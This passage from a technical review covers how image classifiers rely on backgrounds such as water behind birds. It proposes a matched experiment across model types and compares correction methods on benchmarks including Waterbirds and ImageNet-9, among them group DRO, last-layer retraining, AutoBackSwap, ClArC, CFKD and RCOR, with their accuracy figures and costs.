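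BagNets might therefore raise more false alarms on empty scenes, but they could also learn to give water very little weight. Only a test on images with changed backgrounds can show which happens.

### A matched experiment

Testing whether the type of model explains the difference requires at least a Fisher vector classifier built on SIFT, a BagNet and a ResNet-50. The Fisher vector classifier and the BagNet both average over patches, and the BagNet shares with the ResNet-50 that it learns its features from labels. All three should be trained on the same photographs. The 5,011 photographs from PASCAL VOC are too few to train a network from scratch, but ImageNet-9 has 5,045 for each of its nine groups.

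Pre-training needs a separate comparison because a SIFT Fisher vector has almost nothing to pre-train. Its vocabulary is learned without labels, and its final weights are specific to particular classes. Researchers could build a Fisher vector on a pre-trained network's features and compare it with a BagNet and a ResNet-50 that had the same pre-training.

One could train several sizes of each model and compare those with equal accuracy on objects with backgrounds from their own class. Stopping the stronger network's training early would be a poor way to match accuracy, since networks often learn shortcuts first. The comparison would use the background gap, which doesn't require heatmaps, LRP rules or boxes drawn around relevance. ImageNet-9 has 4,050 test objects. If changing the background changes whether the answer is correct for 15% of them, the gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15/4050}$,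 or about 0.6 points, so a difference of 2 points between two models would be detectable.

| Result at equal accuracy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Fisher vector and BagNet both have larger gaps than ResNet-50 | averaging patches increases reliance on context |
| Only the Fisher vector has a larger gap | features that ignore the labels are the cause |
| All three gaps are about the same | data and accuracy explained the 2016 difference |

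Several studies have made parts of this comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) fine-tuned a BagNet and a ResNet-50, both pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise closed contours. The two models are a matched pair, but the task tests their use of shape, not background. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019) varied the patch size of BagNet-like networks and kept their capacity similar by making the layers 2.5 times as wide, to compensate for the weights lost along with the larger filters. *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation* (2015) fed the same network's features either into a Fisher vector or through fully connected layers, and tested both on photographs of 200 bird species, with and without cropping to the bird. Cropping also enlarges the bird, so this test cannot isolate the effect of the background.

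Two studies provide most of the methods needed for the swap itself. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs ImageNet-9 pictures so that the object's pixels, size and position stay fixed while the background changes from the right class to a random one. It also compares each picture with a version that has no natural background. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) comes closest to the full design. It fine-tuned six architectures on four versions of the training pictures, with two random seeds each, for a total of 48 models. The six include convolutional networks and vision transformers but no model that averages small patches. Adding a BagNet would test the effect of averaging, but not of learned features.

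An average over nine broad groups could still hide the effect, because the 2016 difference was concentrated in boats, aeroplanes and birds. The experiment would need separate results for these classes and real photographs of empty sea and sky.

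## Training methods that reduce background reliance, and their costs

A developer who finds a context shortcut can change the training data, the loss or part of the trained network, or have a classifier score the object separately from the whole photograph. Most of these methods require knowing in advance where the object is, which photographs break the pattern, or what the cue is.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

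Researchers usually test such methods on Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training pictures in each of the four groups:

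| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures. A classifier that detected only water would be right 95% of the time on pictures with the same mix, and wrong about every bird on a mismatched background. *Worst-group accuracy* exposes this by measuring accuracy in each group $g$ and reporting the lowest value:

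$$\text{WGA}=\min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

The water detector would score zero.

Ordinary training gives very different results on Waterbirds in different studies, which makes the studies hard to compare. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% with a pre-trained ResNet-50. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas got 88.5% on a corrected version of the data (*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, 2025).

### Training for the worst group

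Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for about 1% of it. Sagawa and colleagues proposed *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $\ell$ is the loss on one picture and $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$. In practice, as Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the program updates the network on all groups at once but multiplies each group's loss by a factor that grows while that loss is high.

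A large network can memorise the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so its loss on them falls to almost zero even though it still can't recognise a new waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore penalised large weights heavily and stopped training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group, because networks generalise worse on small groups. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

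Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training and validation picture. In Roder and Schweighofer's test, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2%. Janouskova and colleagues quote an earlier result of 89.3%. One possible reason for the gap is that Roder and Schweighofer used overall accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using the background labels for that choice.

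### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a method that needs less computation in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). They train a network as usual, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from every group.

Suppose the last layer receives two features. The first is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the second is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If ordinary training has set their weights to 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores $1-2=-1$, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the second feature agrees with the label only half the time, so retraining moves its weight towards zero. The same bird then scores about $+1$.

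Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's test. The other layers were frozen, so the gain must come from features the network was already computing. It had encoded the bird well enough to recognise it, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on stacked images still represent the half that does not affect their predictions.

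However, the network in this test had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. The useful features may have come from that pre-training, so the result doesn't show that training on Waterbirds alone would produce them.

The method needs background labels only for the balanced set, but the smallest group limits that set's size. There are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so a set balanced across the four groups can hold at most 224. Kirichenko and colleagues also recommend using pictures that the network has not trained on.

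### Swapping the backgrounds automatically

Both methods need some training pictures in which the background doesn't match the object. Roder and Schweighofer tested what happens without them by removing all 240 from the training set. The table gives worst-group and overall accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Worst, all pictures | Overall, all pictures | Worst, matched only | Overall, matched only |
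|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

Without mismatched pictures, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. The last two methods create the missing combinations. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) use the exact outline of the object in every training picture, and add one loss for pictures with a new background and another for pictures with the object removed. AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer's own method, needs only rough outlines for a few hundred pictures:

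1. An annotator divides each of 287 training pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the cells that contain part of the bird. This took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these grids to find the bird in the other pictures.
3. The program cuts out each bird with a strict mask, so that little background comes with it. It uses a more generous mask to remove the bird from the background, so that no piece of the bird stays behind.
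4. An inpainting network, which fills holes in pictures, completes the background.
5. The program resizes, shifts and rotates the bird, then pastes it onto a background chosen at random.
6. The classifier trains on the new pictures.

The method doesn't need labels showing which backgrounds contain water. For each bird, the program picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from that class. About 95% of waterbird backgrounds and 5% of landbird backgrounds show water, so each kind of bird appears on water about half the time.

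The quality of the filled-in background mattered little, as filling the hole with the average colour of the rest of the picture lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Accuracy fell sharply, however, when the masks covered only cells that lay entirely inside the bird, probably because pieces of the bird then stayed in the background. Masking every cell that touched the bird did little harm.

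Roder and Schweighofer also generated pictures of four types of vehicle, each with its own usual surroundings in training and different ones in the test. Overall test accuracy was 37.9% with ordinary training and 95.3% with AutoBackSwap. The gain was smaller on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. On one of its hard versions, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.7%, but a large CLIP model with no training on the task reached 92.8%. The same CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5% on Waterbirds, so it isn't a general solution.

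#### What the overall accuracy leaves out

A method can raise overall accuracy on Waterbirds while losing accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings, because many of the test pictures have mismatched backgrounds. These mismatches are why a network trained only on matched pictures gets just 68.4% right. AutoBackSwap's rise in overall accuracy from 93.6% to 95.0% therefore doesn't rule out such a loss.

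The benchmarks also don't measure whether training on pasted pictures lowers accuracy on real photographs, because the Waterbirds test pictures are pasted too, and the dog and vehicle pictures are generated. On ImageNet-9, training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on original photographs by about 13 points. AutoBackSwap might do better, but nobody has shown this on unedited photographs. A classifier trained on pasted pictures also learns to ignore water, even when the boat is far off in haze and the water would help identify it.

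### Removing or penalising a known cue

Swapping backgrounds is a roundabout way to remove a mark as small as a copyright tag. Deleting every tagged photograph would work, but it would discard about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) propose two alternatives, which they call Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both first use SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to find the cue and the photographs that contain it.

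The first alternative adds the cue to images of other classes and continues training. If images of cats and cars carry the tag as often as images of horses do, the tag no longer predicts "horse". Adding a tag is easier than removing one, because an opaque tag has replaced the pixels beneath it.

The second alternative, *projective ClArC*, removes the cue inside the network and needs little or no retraining. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations (the outputs of one layer) for photographs with the cue from those for photographs without it. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, along which the cue changes the activations. A new layer then replaces each activation $a$ with

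$$h(a)=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average activation for photographs without the cue. Suppose the first of two numbers measures how horse-like a photograph is and the second how strongly it shows a tag, so that $v=(0,1)$. If $z=(2,\,0.1)$, an activation of $(3,5)$ becomes $(3,\,0.1)$. The tag has gone and the horse is unchanged.

This leaves the object's features intact only if the network stores the cue separately from the object. If the estimated direction were $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the layer would also remove 36% of any difference in the horse feature. It would do this on every photograph, with or without a tag, so the method can lower accuracy on ordinary images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) report that ClArC significantly reduced reliance on such cues in ImageNet and in two other datasets, one of faces and one of skin lesions.

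Other methods add a penalty during training. Ross and colleagues introduced one in 2017 under the name *Right for the Right Reasons*. It penalises importance scores in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. In a simple form, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the set of pixels outside the object, $R_q$ is the relevance of pixel $q$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires a mask for each training picture but no knowledge of the particular cue. It would also discourage legitimate uses of the background, such as correcting for the lighting.

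Anders, Weber and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network can be changed to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same. A blank background in the heatmap therefore does not guarantee that the network ignores the background, and it is especially weak evidence after this kind of training.

*Right-reason ClArC* penalises sensitivity to one known cue. The penalty is $(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2$, where $\nabla_a f$ is the gradient of the score with respect to a layer's activations and $v$ is the cue's direction in that layer. It is zero when a small move along $v$ doesn't change the score. The method needs no masks, but someone must know what the cue is and label examples of it.

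### Correction with eight exceptions

Delzer and Bender compared five methods under much harder conditions than Waterbirds. Eight tests used four collections, each in two versions with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. The smallest groups had eight pictures for training and two for validation. A ninth test used a naturally unbalanced collection of microscope images of ovarian follicles. Only one of the cues, background brightness, is a background cue in the ordinary sense. The others were the strength of a watermark, a person's gender, the colour cast of a hospital's slides and the size of a follicle.

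The fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), alters each picture slightly so that the network's answer changes. A teacher then judges whether the object itself has changed class. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. The averages below, in per cent, come from the published results for the nine tests.

| Method | What it needs | Average over groups | Worst group |
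|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | class labels | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels for a balanced set | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | group labels throughout | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| Projective ClArC | labelled examples of the cue | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| Right-reason ClArC | labelled examples of the cue | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | a reliable teacher and an image generator | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD did best on average, but the comparison favours it. Bender is one of its developers, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse pictures the network had already seen, which its inventors advise against. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, leaving almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, with 93 pictures per group, last-layer retraining raised the group average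 from 72.5% to 82.7%.

CFKD also failed on one version of the cancer slides. Average group accuracy did not change, but worst-group accuracy dropped from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures sometimes fell sharply. In one test, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness was the shortcut. Before correction, the network was almost always right when the two brightnesses matched. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 1.8% to 50.3%, but average accuracy over all four groups was only 61.3%. Accuracy on the two groups with matching brightnesses can therefore have averaged at most 72%, a drop of more than 25 points.

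All the figures in the table depend on the group labels being correct. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to find the groups instead, they got usable labels in only five of the nine tests, often after sorting the clusters by hand. In one test, only 6 of the 30 pictures SpRAy put in a group belonged there. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, right-reason ClArC lowered the group average to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. On the portraits, SpRAy tended to group pictures by background colour rather than gender, so it may have found an unplanned context cue.

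Choosing between corrected networks was also unreliable, because each of the smallest groups had only two validation pictures. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a one-in-four chance of getting both pictures right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, at least one would almost certainly get both right. This mattered most for the two ClArC methods, which have many settings to try.

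### Scoring the object and the whole photograph separately

Most of these methods try to make the classifier ignore the background, but Janouskova and colleagues argue that context is often useful and that a classifier should still be able to use it when the object is unclear. Their method, RCOR, makes one prediction from a crop of the object and another from the whole photograph.

A general-purpose detector proposes boxes that may contain an object, without identifying it, and gives each box $k$ an *objectness* score $w_k$. The classifier labels the crop from each box with confidence $p_k$, and the program keeps the crop with the highest product $w_kp_k$. It then compares this product with $w_1p_F$, where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score and $p_F$ is the classifier's confidence on the whole photograph, and outputs the label with the larger value.

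In one example, a CLIP model classified a crop as "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole photograph as "car" with 80%. RCOR correctly chose "car". In another, the model classified the crop as "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole photograph as "tennis ball" with 89%, and RCOR correctly chose "apple".

RCOR works without retraining the classifier and needs no group labels, masks or knowledge of the cue. It requires a detector that can find the object, and it runs the classifier several times per photograph. The table gives percentage accuracy for a small ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. Hard ImageNet contains classes with a strong link between object and background, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

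| Test photographs | Whole photograph | Centre crop | Object crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
| CounterAnimal, common surroundings | 87.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| CounterAnimal, uncommon surroundings | 71.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, RCOR raised accuracy by a percentage point, while using the object crop alone lowered it slightly. The difference was larger for SigLIP2, a model trained on images and captions. Its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.2% with the object crop and rose to 82.4% with RCOR. Context also helped to identify fungi, whose surroundings are a real clue to the species. With a classifier retrained on crops, accuracy was 45.0% using the crop, 47.6% using the whole photograph and 48.2% using both.

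Some of the gain has little to do with context. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that combining two predictions often improves accuracy anyway. For animals in uncommon surroundings, a plain centre crop achieved most of the improvement, probably because it enlarges the animal. On ImageNet-A, finding the object mattered much more.

RCOR can still fail when the classifier is confident for the wrong reason. On Spawrious, a network retrained on crops got 94.3% right from the crop alone, but accuracy was only 83.0% when RCOR combined that network with the whole-photograph network, which had learned to rely on backgrounds. A picture of empty sea could cause the same problem. The detector always supplies at least one box, even if it contains only waves. If the classifier is unsure about that box but confident that the whole scene shows a boat, RCOR will answer "boat".
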